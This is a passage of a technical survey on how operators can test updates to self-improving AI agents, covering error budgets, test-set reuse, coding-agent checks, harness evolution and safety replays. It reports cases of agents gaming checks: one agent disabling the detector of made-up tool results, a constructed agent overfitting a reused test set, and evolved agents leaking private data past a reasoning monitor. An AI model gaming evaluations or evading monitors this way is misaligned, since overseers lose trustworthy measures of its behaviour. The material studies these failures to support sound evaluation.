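Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit on errors over an agent's whole history. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and divide one error budget, δ, among all the attempts. One of their schedules gives attempt number k this share:

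αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the agent runs. In the betting test, the threshold rises from 20 to 40 for the first attempt and to 2,200 for the tenth. At a stake of 0.5, a candidate needs ten straight wins to pass on the first attempt and 19 on the tenth.

The probability that the agent ever accepts a change that brings no improvement is guaranteed to be at most δ. This guarantee requires the operator to freeze the candidate before drawing fresh evidence, fix the attempt's share of the budget before seeing any results, and count failed attempts against the budget. It also requires that the agent cannot alter the evaluator, the data or the accounts. If the measure also stays the same, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent's true performance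 will never fall, but it is not guaranteed to improve.

In a short run of the method with an image classifier, the first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on 25,000 newly drawn ones, so it became the incumbent. The second gained 0.4 points on the development images. On the new draws, it corrected 401 of the incumbent's errors but made 405 new ones, so the incumbent stayed. Greedy acceptance would have adopted the second candidate because of its gain on the development images. Both draws came from one fixed pool of images, so the guarantee covers accuracy only on that pool.

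*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds this kind of budget into a larger system for agents that edit their own harness. Each decision produces a certificate that records the verdict and the share of the budget used. When the evidence is too weak, the system returns "no solution found" and keeps the incumbent. The system also subtracts an allowance from the measured gain, because an edit can change the situations the agent later faces. Each statistical component has a published proof, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combination remains safe when the agent generates its own proposals. In single runs with two strong models, the system solved four or five more of 52 software tasks. Sengupta left the acceptance test out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so these results are not evidence for the test.

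The constraints in the declaration need tests too, but small permitted losses can add up. If each update may lose up to one point on older tasks, ten updates in a row could each lose a point. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical prediction models, where this gradual decline is called bio-creep. Lonkar proposes comparing the candidate with the incumbent on the main measure, but with a fixed earlier version on everything that must not get worse. Each comparison gets its own share of the error budget.

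### How to reuse a test set

Operators often can't collect fresh evidence for every attempt. An operator with 500 labelled tasks may have to use the same 500 for every decision. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues described a reusable holdout, a test set that can be used for many successive analyses because each one reveals only limited information about it. Sun and colleagues also point to a method for competition leaderboards that publishes a new score only if it is significantly better than the last. They acknowledge that reused benchmarks have often shown less overfitting in practice than the worst case allows.

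Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate, if any, the operator accepted, not scores or results on individual tasks. The agent can still learn from development data, but the test set can influence its proposals only through the history of decisions. This lets Sun and colleagues list every possible history and make the test strict enough to cover all of them at once.

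For each comparison in round t, after p earlier acceptances and with K candidates per round, the permitted error is:

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances in the earlier rounds. In round ten, with eight candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, the acceptances could have fallen in 36 different pairs of rounds, with eight possible winners in each round, which makes 2,304 histories. With α at 5%, each comparison gets an error rate of about two in a billion. That rate is split equally between the paired test and an estimate of the size of the gain, so a candidate would need at least 30 wins without a loss. If the operator always uses development data to pick one candidate per round and tests only that one, 21 wins are enough.

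Sun and colleagues show that an agent could exploit a test even if it learns only whether each update passed. Their artificial agent attaches a pointless tweak to a small real improvement, adjusted so that the pair passes only if the tweak happens to score well on the test set. After enough acceptances, the agent knows which tweaks score well there by luck. It combines them into one candidate that scores well on the test set but is no better elsewhere. For a broad class of tests, Sun and colleagues prove that this will almost certainly work in the long run unless the threshold rises fast enough with the number of acceptances.

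REUSE guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement on the population the tasks came from. The guarantee requires that the test set be a random sample of that population and not have been used in developing the agent. The decisions must also be the only information that gets back to the agent. A single leaked score would break the guarantee, and so would test tasks that the model had seen in training.

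### What stricter tests cost

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules on a machine-learning program that classifies types of forest. They did not test it on a deployed agent. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. Another 50,000 examples, which none of the rules could use, showed which accepted changes were false. The share of false changes reached 20.7% under one greedy rule, while REUSE accepted none in 60 runs. These are the results for four of the rules:

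| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | Final gain in points | Final gain with 10,000 test examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the best of eight if it beats the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Paired test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally among all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

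The first three columns of figures are for a test set of 2,000 examples. At that size, dividing the budget equally prevented false changes but lost two-thirds of the gain. With 10,000 examples, the same rule lost little of the gain. The test at 5% per candidate is a fixed-sample substitute for PACE, so its four false changes are not evidence against PACE's betting test.

The first row weakens the case for strict tests, because greedy acceptance made 75 false changes and still ended with the same accuracy as REUSE. Wu and colleagues found something similar in simulations. Their shared budget cut the proportion of runs with a false acceptance to under 0.2%, from nearly 4% with a 5% test for each candidate. But almost all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the agents improved less and needed more evaluations.

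Useless changes matter more in a deployed agent than in these experiments because each one requires another staged release and another round of checks. A change that doesn't affect the main measure may also do harm that nobody is measuring. An operator has reason to be strict about accepting updates when releases are expensive or hard to reverse. ZayxShawn considers PACE the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless change.

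Small gains are the most likely to be missed. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 on average and PACE gained 14. With the stake λ at 0.5, wealth tends to shrink over a long series unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ, so a steady but modest improvement will probably fail. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues gave a candidate a 55% chance of winning each task and allowed up to 512 tasks. Their test accepted it 29% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but only 5% of the time with the tenth attempt's share of the error budget. No test could have accepted it more than 15% of the time with that share and that many tasks, so a higher rate would have required more tasks or a larger budget.

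The hypothetical software firm would run into the same limit if it used its 500 sealed bugs for every decision. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent differ on 50 of them. An ordinary paired test at 5% requires 32 wins to 18 losses, a measured gain of 2.8 points. REUSE, with one candidate per round, requires 35 to 15 in the first round, or 4 points. By round ten, after two acceptances, it requires 43 to 7, or 7.2 points, so the firm could no longer confirm a gain of five points, its declared minimum. Passing would also show only that the gain is above zero. To show a gain of at least five points, the firm would have to test against that figure, which takes even more evidence.

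Strict testing also slows adoption, because fresh cases take time to arrive and the candidate stays frozen until they do. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, their method needed 8.9 times as many evaluations as a quick screen on eight tasks. The screen alone let a bad change through in 76.5% of runs on one version of the problem, but in none on a harder version, so the extra testing had no benefit there. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a fixed lifetime budget will eventually stop accepting changes. Starting a new budget would allow it to accept changes again, but the original guarantee would no longer apply.

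An operator who plans a single replacement on a set date can avoid most of these drawbacks by running one paired test on sealed tasks. The betting test is more useful when evaluations are expensive and results arrive one at a time. A budget for the whole run makes sense when the agent will propose many changes without supervision.

### What no acceptance test can repair

These tests show only that one version scores higher than another on a given measure and population of tasks. Wu and colleagues state that no division of the error budget can make up for a wrong objective, contaminated data or an evaluator that has changed. If the shop measures success by customers' ratings, the rule that refunds every missing parcel could win eight disputes in a row and pass the betting test, and more data would make its acceptance more certain.

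The population of disputes can also change after a valid test. A sample of last quarter's disputes supports conclusions only about similar disputes. If the shop then switches to a courier that never asks for signatures, the refund rule that pays when no signature is on record will pay almost everyone, and the shop can't use the earlier result to estimate what that will cost. Wu and colleagues note that giving each new period its own error budget does not solve this problem. The shop has to draw a new sample from the disputes it now receives and test the rule again.

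## How to test updates in software engineering with executable checks

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and repairs software. Its operator has an advantage over the online shop's operator, because running a program settles many questions about whether it works. For example, a test can show whether a payment program charges a test card exactly once, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's mood. Executable checks need few enough resources to run on every update. But each check covers less than people tend to assume, and developers designed most of them to test programs rather than agents that change themselves.

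### What each check can establish

Suppose the invented firm's payment software sometimes charges customers twice when they double-click. The agent writes a patch that ignores a second payment if the same customer pays the same amount within a minute.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it could miss in this patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run | The code is well formed and, in many languages, its data types match | Whether anyone pays the right amount |
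| Unit tests, which run small parts of a program on chosen inputs | A double click now causes one charge | A customer who buys the same ticket twice on purpose and pays for one |
| Regression suite, a collection of tests kept from earlier work | Behaviour that somebody once recorded still works | The second ticket again, if no earlier test covers it |
| Static analysis, which searches code for known faults without running it | The code matches none of the listed faults, such as a password stored in plain text | The same rule copied into all four payment programs, so that every later change needs four edits |
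| Production telemetry, which means measurements from live software | How often real customers see errors or double charges | The unpaid tickets, because double charges fall to zero and the patch looks like a success |

Nobody at the firm wrote down that customers may buy two tickets, because it seemed obvious. Security checks have similar gaps. A static analyser can detect a common fault, but it will probably not detect that a customer could exploit the one-minute rule to get free tickets.

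The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch can work without being secure or well written. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured part of this gap in 2026. It asked maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review agent-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected about half. That share may be lower today, because the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their patches after feedback.

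### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose the problems most likely to have flaws, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems, about 82 in total, still make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken.

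A flawed test is especially harmful when its results determine which updates an agent keeps. If a test requires a function name that the bug report never mentions, a correct patch fails unless the agent guesses the name. An update that only makes the agent better at guessing such names or recalling the published answer will still raise its score, so the operator will adopt the update even though the agent is no better at repairing software.

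Tasks that models rarely solve need the closest checking, because broken tasks are probably more common among them. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks for improving their agents, favouring ones that models rarely solved. They confirmed that all 100 would run, but compared the instructions with the tests for only a sample. An operator with a few hundred tasks can check more thoroughly by having a developer confirm, before the tasks are sealed, that each test accepts a known correct patch, rejects a deliberately faulty one, and accepts a second correct patch written differently.

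### Testing a change to the agent

Passing good tests is evidence that a patch works, but Zhou and colleagues treat the value of an agent update as a separate question, because an agent can save a bad lesson from a successful repair or a useful diagnosis from a failed one. For example, after fixing the double charge, the agent might save the rule "ignore repeated requests". That rule would do harm in a program where a customer retries an order cancellation after her first request failed. The operator can judge the rule only on later tasks in which the agent uses it.

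If an update changes the harness's code, the operator can first test that code like any other program. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many faulty changes such tests catch in mini-swe-agent, a coding agent whose harness is a few hundred lines of Python. They had GPT-5.4 revise eight parts of the harness. Some revisions preserved its behaviour, while others changed it in a plausible but faulty way, for example by reusing a stored result from a function whose result changes over time. After two people checked the revisions, the set contained 217 that changed behaviour and 253 that preserved it. The project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the 217.

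Cheng and colleagues then built a new test suite for each part using mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. Their system, TESEARCH, has a language model write many suites and looks for a small one that catches most of the planted faults. The new suites rejected 59.9% of the behaviour-changing revisions and 4.0% of the harmless ones, and took 3.5 seconds per decision. In the part that sends requests to the model, rejections rose from 2.6% to 42.1%.

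Even the better suites missed four in ten. They also count every change from the incumbent's behaviour as a fault, even when it corrects a mistake, although an operator usually wants an update to change something. They suit edits that should only make the agent faster or tidier. For any other update, the operator can use the failed tests as a list of side effects to explain, but still has to run the agent on tasks.

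### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known early demonstration of this approach. Like the statistical version described earlier, it replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a test. It starts from one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies a record of its failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code, while the underlying model stays the same. The new agent then attempts a set of benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better agent later.

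The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The search used tasks from the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may be adaptation to them. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues also reported gains when they moved the evolved agents to other models and languages. When the researchers rewarded agents for no longer making up results from tools they hadn't run, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the check that detected made-up results.

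Many systems now search for better harnesses in a similar way, called harness evolution. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gains come from better harnesses or just from making many attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, they gave one evolution method the same budget as a much simpler method that leaves the agent unchanged and lets it try each task five times. When the benchmark's tests were used to pick out a successful attempt, repeated attempts averaged 82.0% across three models, compared with 69.7% for the evolved harness with one attempt and 67.6% for the original harness. This comparison favors repeated attempts, since few operators have hidden tests for each new job. When the model had to choose among its own attempts, the lead shrank, with repeated attempts scoring 72.3% and harness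 evolution 67.4%.

An evolved harness could still help later if the operator reuses it on new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving harnesses on 45 of the tasks, using ten more to choose a version, and measuring that version on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each of those 34 tasks is worth nearly three points, so the test could have missed a small gain.

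*Raven* (2026) reports more encouraging results from HarnessBank, in which evolved harnesses for one mid-sized model raised success on held-out tasks in all seven benchmarks, by up to 15.4 points. Wang and colleagues also found large gains in games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. But the model adapted the harness to each game separately, so this isn't evidence that one harness would help in games the model had not played.

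How much room an agent has left to improve probably explains some of the disagreement. Xia and colleagues express the effect of an update as follows:

net gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

Here p is the incumbent's success rate, r is the share of its failures that the update fixes, and q is the share of its successes that the update breaks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent started at 20% on SWE-bench. At that success rate, an update that fixes 10% of the agent's failures adds eight percentage points, and it would have to break 40% of the agent's successes to cancel the gain. For an agent that starts at 80%, fixing 10% of its failures adds only two points, and breaking 2.5% of its successes cancels that gain.

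Xia and colleagues tested several methods on an agent that already solved 73.2% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. One method, Self-Harness, turned failure into success in 13.3% of all runs and success into failure in 13.0%. Another, Meta-Harness, raised the agent's score by 2.0 points on the tasks the method had learned from but lowered it by 4.1 on DeepSWE. Their own method, TransHarness, gives the agent advice only in certain situations, such as telling it to recheck the requirements once the tests pass. It turned failure into success about as often as Self-Harness but success into failure in only 9.7% of runs, for a net gain of 3.2 points.

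The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.8, so the result alone does not establish an improvement. Scores rose in all 12 tested combinations of model, harness and benchmark, which supports an improvement, though many of these combinations share the same tasks. When TransHarness learned from only 25 or 50 tasks instead of 100, it made the agent worse on DeepSWE.

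### Counting what an update breaks

A net score hides these exchanges, so the operator should count them. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) builds a release process around this count. The pipeline keeps one official version of the agent, runs it on a development set, and records each step. Programs such as unit tests score the results where they can. A separate model, which cannot see the agent's prompts or code, describes symptoms of failure, such as a missing step or an invalid tool call. The pipeline then writes and runs scripts to count the symptoms, and uses the counts to propose a single candidate with a stated purpose.

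The candidate attempts the same tasks, and the pipeline lists which ones changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail. It promotes the candidate only if most of the fixes are of the intended kind and few tasks that used to pass now fail. On StableToolBench, a test of how agents use software tools, one candidate fixed 42 cases and broke 28. A rule based on the average would have accepted it, but Zhang's gate rejected it because it broke 4.0% of the cases that had worked. No accepted candidate broke more than 0.7%.

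The payments firm could face the same choice. Suppose it tries a candidate on 200 bugs:

| Type of bug | Number | Incumbent fixes | Candidate fixes | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display errors | 80 | 50 | 62 | 14 | 2 |
| Failed payments | 80 | 44 | 56 | 14 | 2 |
| Double charges | 40 | 34 | 26 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 200 | 128 | 144 | 28 | 12 |

The success rate rises from 64% to 72%, and with 28 wins to 12 losses, the candidate passes a paired test at the 5% level. But it fixes only 65% of double-charge bugs, down from 85%, and these bugs take customers' money. The candidate has eight losses and no wins on them, which would happen about once in 256 times if the versions were equally good, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The firm should reject the candidate and add a limit for double charges to its declaration, which currently sets no separate limit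 for any type of bug.

A developer reading the eight cases may find a simple cause. Xia and colleagues describe a proposed instruction to run the existing tests before finishing and fix any failures. A reviewer found a run in which the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so the revised instruction is to repair failures caused by the agent's own change and report the others.

Some flips between pass and fail are noise, which the firm can again estimate by running the unchanged incumbent twice. If the candidate doesn't break clearly more cases than the incumbent's second run does, a strict limit on broken cases will mostly reject candidates because of chance.

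Zhang also ran the pipeline without its gate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Regressions rose from 18 to 95, and the final test score was 35.0%, compared with 34.2% with the gate. The score difference means little, because Zhang reports 35.5% for the full pipeline on WebArena elsewhere. There were four "bad releases" without the gate and none with it, but Zhang defines a bad release by its number of regressions, which the gate limits. A more informative experiment let the critic see the agent's design. The pass rate on the development tasks rose by five points, but the test score fell and the regression rate more than doubled. The gate reuses the development set in every round, so an operator who adopts it still needs sealed tasks and the corrections for repeated testing described earlier.

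### Tests that the agent writes itself

The reliability of these checks depends on who writes them. An agent that repairs software often writes tests as it works, which is good practice, but those tests may reflect its misunderstandings. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, a language model rewrote both the program and its tests. A hidden evaluation then measured how well the program played under slightly different conditions, such as a control that sometimes repeats the last move.

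In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but fifteen of the programs played worse than random. Some models never found a useful strategy, while others found one and later overwrote it. In one run of Breakout, the hidden score went from 17.6 to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while nearly all of the agent's own tests passed throughout.

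Stricter rules for the agent's tests did not solve this. Guo and colleagues tried one rule that forbade the agent to weaken its tests and, separately, another that required each candidate to beat a trivial player. Under each rule, four of six models did worse at Breakout than with no rule. Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit called SEAL. It compares the candidate with the incumbent, keeps the incumbent if the candidate is clearly worse, and shows the agent only its decision to accept or reject the change. All six models did better with SEAL than without protection.

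That comparison did not hold the number of proposals equal. A smaller comparison of four models did, and the average final score was 7.7 without a gate and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the current version when a candidate failed reached 13.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to reject a change, and the agent's own tests were often good enough for that. The hidden audit added a smaller improvement, though it once accepted a program that played worse than the one it replaced.

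Atari is a hard case because the agent has to discover what good play looks like. The closest equivalent in software is a request such as "make the checkout code easier to maintain", where the agent has to decide what counts as success. A bug report with a reproducible fault gives a coding agent an outside standard from the start.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, studied weight updates by retraining four small code models on their own output for five rounds, using different filters to choose the programs for the next round. Every model ended below its starting point under every filter. In the clearest failure, a model rated its own programs more and more highly while it solved fewer benchmark problems.

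Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification, but their results support this only in part. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, self-review had the best final score for three of the four models. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder, fell from 37.2% to 12.2% with self-review, to 9.8% with a compiler check and to 4.3% with no filter. On another benchmark, MBPP+, the compiler check did better than self-review for the same model. The compiler check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%, but a program can run and still do the wrong thing. None of the outside filters in the main comparison tested whether a program solved its task, so the experiment shows how little a weak outside check achieves but not what a strong one would do.

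### The minimum evidence for an update

Zhou and colleagues recommend much the same comparison as the firm's declaration, with regressions and costs reported alongside gains. An operator deciding on a real update needs some additions, because tests can be wrong and passing patches can be poor:

| Evidence | What the operator records | Grounds for refusing the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change | A frozen copy of the candidate, the exact edits and the types of task they should improve | The copy under test differs from the one proposed for release |
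| Harness checks | Results from the compiler, static analysis and a regression suite built from the incumbent | A failure that the stated purpose does not explain |
| Task results | Both versions on sealed tasks, with the same model and budget and several runs each | A gain below the declared minimum |
| A simple rival | The incumbent with the same extra money spent on more attempts | The rival does as well at no greater cost |
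| Flips | Every case fixed or broken, grouped by type and by the harm a failure would cause | More breaks than noise explains in a type where failure is serious |
| Unfamiliar work | Results from a code repository that played no part in the update | A clear loss |
| Test quality | Who wrote the deciding tests, and how they treat known good and bad patches | The agent wrote or saw them, or they reject correct work |
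| Human review | Maintainers' verdicts on a random sample of passing patches from both versions, with the version hidden | The candidate's patches are less secure or harder to maintain |

An edit that should only make the harness faster needs only the harness checks, a modest set of tasks to confirm that success rates hold, and a measurement of the time saved. A new prompt or a rewritten control program needs every row. For the payments firm, human review would be the most expensive check, but it is the only one likely to catch the customer with two tickets before release. If the reviewers miss her too, the firm will find the fault in live measurements only if it compares tickets issued with payments received as well as counting double charges.

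## How to test persistent digital agents with replays and backtests

A persistent digital agent works for the same person or organisation for weeks and carries its memory and skills from one task to the next. Office assistants, customer-service agents, and agents that trade or make forecasts can work this way. Executable checks cover only part of these agents' work. For example, a program can confirm that a meeting is in the calendar, but not that the assistant was right to give a client's home address to the caterer.

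Operators of these agents rely more on replays and backtests. In a replay, the operator saves a set of tasks with the files and messages they need, then runs different versions of the agent on them. In a backtest, the operator runs the agent through past records in date order, as in the shop's trial on old disputes.

### Why one score is not enough

As with coding agents, a final average can hide what a persistent agent has lost. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents practise first on 50 requests with missing details, where they should ask the user, and then on 50 complete requests, where a needless question counts against them. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the only feedback they received was whether they had succeeded.

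The agents learned in different ways. ReasoningBank saves lessons in memory and retrieves the one that best matches each new request. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's prompt, and Meta-Harness can change the prompt, memory, skills and control code. The table gives each method's gain over the original agent on held-out tasks, in percentage points:

| Method | Incomplete requests, just after practice | Incomplete requests, at the end | Complete requests, at the end | Final average |
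| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −2.0 | +4.8 |

The final averages are almost the same, but the agents behave differently. GEPA's agent learned to ask about missing details in 29.8% of its attempts at incomplete requests. After practising on complete requests, it asked in only 11.2% and lost 13 of the 15.5 points it had gained. Meta-Harness kept its gain on incomplete requests and ended slightly below the original agent on complete ones. With 50 test tasks of each kind, a two-point difference may be noise, but a 13-point loss is less likely to be.

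A success rate also doesn't measure cost. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents each of 12 easy computer tasks three times, followed by two variants with different details, such as another file name or website. Two of the agent frameworks, OpenClaw and GenericAgent, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and succeeded 96.7% and 95.0% of the time. But on individual tasks, OpenClaw used up to 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes and that providers charge for.

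Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent should need fewer tokens with practice if it really learns, and they describe OpenClaw as showing "pseudo-evolution" because its token use hardly fell. That is true of the median task, but OpenClaw's average use fell by 41% between the first and third attempts. On the last variant it was 53% below the first attempt, compared with 30% for GenericAgent. With only 12 tasks, a few extreme cases can move an average a long way, so the evidence for the label is thin. The gap in total token use between the two agents is clearer, but Jiang and colleagues attribute it mainly to OpenClaw's failure to compress its prompts, which has little to do with learning.

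### Old tasks, new tasks and changed order

To find out what an agent has gained and lost, the operator keeps a fixed set of held-out tasks for each kind of work, saves a snapshot of the agent at regular intervals, and runs every snapshot on every set. Chen, Huang and colleagues took a snapshot after every 50 tasks and had it try each held-out task eight times. For each kind of work, comparing the latest snapshot with the original agent shows the net gain, and comparing it with the snapshot taken just after the agent practised that work shows how much it has forgotten. On incomplete requests, GEPA's latest snapshot scored 2.5 points higher than the original agent but lower than the snapshot taken just after practice.

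The sets should include work that the agent has not practised yet, because lessons from one kind of work can make it worse at another. In a longer experiment, GEPA's agent practised on two databases and became 6.8 points worse at handling incomplete requests, which it had never seen. Its prompt now included an instruction to explore the database before answering, so it looked things up when it should have asked the user. *SEAGym* (2026), an evaluation environment for self-evolving agents, checks for such effects by letting agents learn from maths and physics questions and testing them on held-back computing and engineering questions.

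An agent may forget little because it has learned little. In the experiment with incomplete and complete requests, Meta-Harness lost only half a point to interference and forgetting, partly because its acceptance check rejected at least half of the proposed changes. When Chen, Huang and colleagues removed the check, the loss rose to 5.5 points. An operator should therefore report how much an agent learned along with how much it forgot.

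Task order also affects the results. In the longer experiment, GEPA's agent ended 5.8 points above the original when four kinds of task arrived in separate blocks, but only 0.9 points above it when they arrived mixed together, because rules competed for space in one prompt. Office work usually arrives mixed. An operator can replay the tasks in their original order and again in a shuffled order, and distrust a gain that appears in only one.

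Jiang and colleagues tested a milder disturbance by placing three unrelated tasks between a task and a later repeat or variant of it. GenericAgent's median token use was still 35% lower on the repeat and 29% lower on the variant. OpenClaw used 13% fewer tokens on the repeat but 22% more on the variant. In some cases, they found that OpenClaw had memorised the answer instead of a method, which doesn't help when a detail changes.

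### A frozen copy as the control

A persistent agent's surroundings change while it learns. The model's provider may release a new version, or the office may switch calendar software. The operator can separate the effects of these changes from learning by running a frozen copy of the original agent on the same tasks at the same time. This comparison also shows whether token use fell because the agent learned or because the provider reused stored text, since the frozen copy benefits from stored text too.

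Safety tests need this control even more. Shao and colleagues compared a coding agent's refusal rates before and after it learned, but overall rates do not link individual failures to earlier updates. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) built a replay to make that link. Its workspace contains 89 files belonging to a fictional person, including email, calendars, and bank and health records. An agent first does ordinary tasks for this person and may update its instructions, memory procedures or skills, depending on the experiment. The researchers then switch learning off and give the agent and its frozen copy the same safety tests, all of which an agent can complete safely.

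For example, an assistant preparing for a medical appointment may have to combine a calendar entry with an insurance record. If it makes a habit of this, it could reveal private medical information when an employer asks about the same afternoon. Across 48 such sequences, 3 models and 3 kinds of update, the agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the frozen copies. The agents that had learned also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the frozen copies failed none.

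The zero results from the method, because Das and colleagues started with tests that the frozen copy had passed and rewrote them up to five times, looking for versions that only the evolved agent failed. Across all 3,435 versions they tried, the evolved agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the frozen copies failed 833 (24%). That eight-point gap is a better guide to the effect of learning, but these versions also came from a search for failures, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Successive versions of one test also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 3,435 separate tests would. One model, Kimi K2.5, did all the rewriting and judging and was also one of the three models tested.

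Agents failed 56% of the tests after changing their skills, compared with 39% after changing their instructions and 37% after changing their memory. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request instead of by default. A monitor that read the Kimi agent's reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by skills, because the reasoning can look harmless while the tool does the damage. The operator therefore has to inspect what the tools produce.

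After blocking such a failure, an operator should let the agent resume learning and then repeat the test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that blocking one harmful action doesn't show that its cause is gone, since the stored item or something derived from it may become active again. The survey of 683 papers found little evidence from tests run after learning had resumed.

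### Switching the memory off

Comparison with a frozen copy shows whether learning as a whole made a difference, but not which update was responsible. To find that out, Das and colleagues note, the operator needs an agent that differs from the evolved one only in the suspected item. The operator can start broadly by running the evolved agent with its memory switched off and everything else unchanged. The difference in results is the memory's contribution. If the memory made results worse, the operator can repeat the run with half of the entries, then a quarter, and so on until they find the harmful entry.

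ReasoningBank is a convenient example because it changes only its memory, so turning the memory off restores the original agent. In the experiment with incomplete and complete requests, the agent scored 4.5 points higher at the end with memory than without it. In another experiment, agents practised on one database after another, and lessons from the first two lowered the score on the third by 3.5 points before the agent had practised on it. ReasoningBank always retrieves the closest lesson, even if nothing in its store is relevant.

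Requiring a minimum similarity would prevent only some of these errors, because people phrase complete and incomplete requests almost identically. By the end, for 52% of the incomplete requests, the agent retrieved a lesson learned from complete ones and so was instructed to act when it should have asked.

If the agent has changed several components, the operator should switch them off one at a time and then in combination. Two lessons can each be harmless alone but conflict when the agent reads them together, so the components' separate effects may not add up to their combined effect.

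### Testing a skill before the agent stores it

Many agents store every skill they write. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with testing each skill first. An agent worked through 50 command-line tasks in each of five rounds and wrote skills based on its attempts. When it stored every skill, its success rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth, when it had 179 skills. When skills had to pass a test before being stored, its success rate rose every round, from 52% to 72%, and it ended with 37 skills.

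The gate works in this order:

1. A program checks that the skill has the required format.
2. The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, which must not lower the success rate.
3. A language model looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions of existing skills.
4. The system combines the surviving skills one at a time, keeping each only if the set does better with it than without it.

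When Shang and colleagues removed the replay in step 2, the final score dropped from 72% to 62%. Without the joint test in step 4, it dropped to 64%. Removing either of the other checks lowered the score by only two to four points, so most of the benefit came from running the agent and measuring the result.

These scores are optimistic, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from the same 50 tasks that supplied the skills. The decline from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks, and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. On 200 short tasks from another benchmark, the agent scored 57.5% with three handwritten skills, 65.5% with everything it had stored and 69.0% with the gated skills. Storing everything still helped on that benchmark, and the gate's advantage was 3.5 points instead of 22. The gate also reuses the same 14 tasks in every round, and each is worth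 seven points, so a skill can easily pass by chance.

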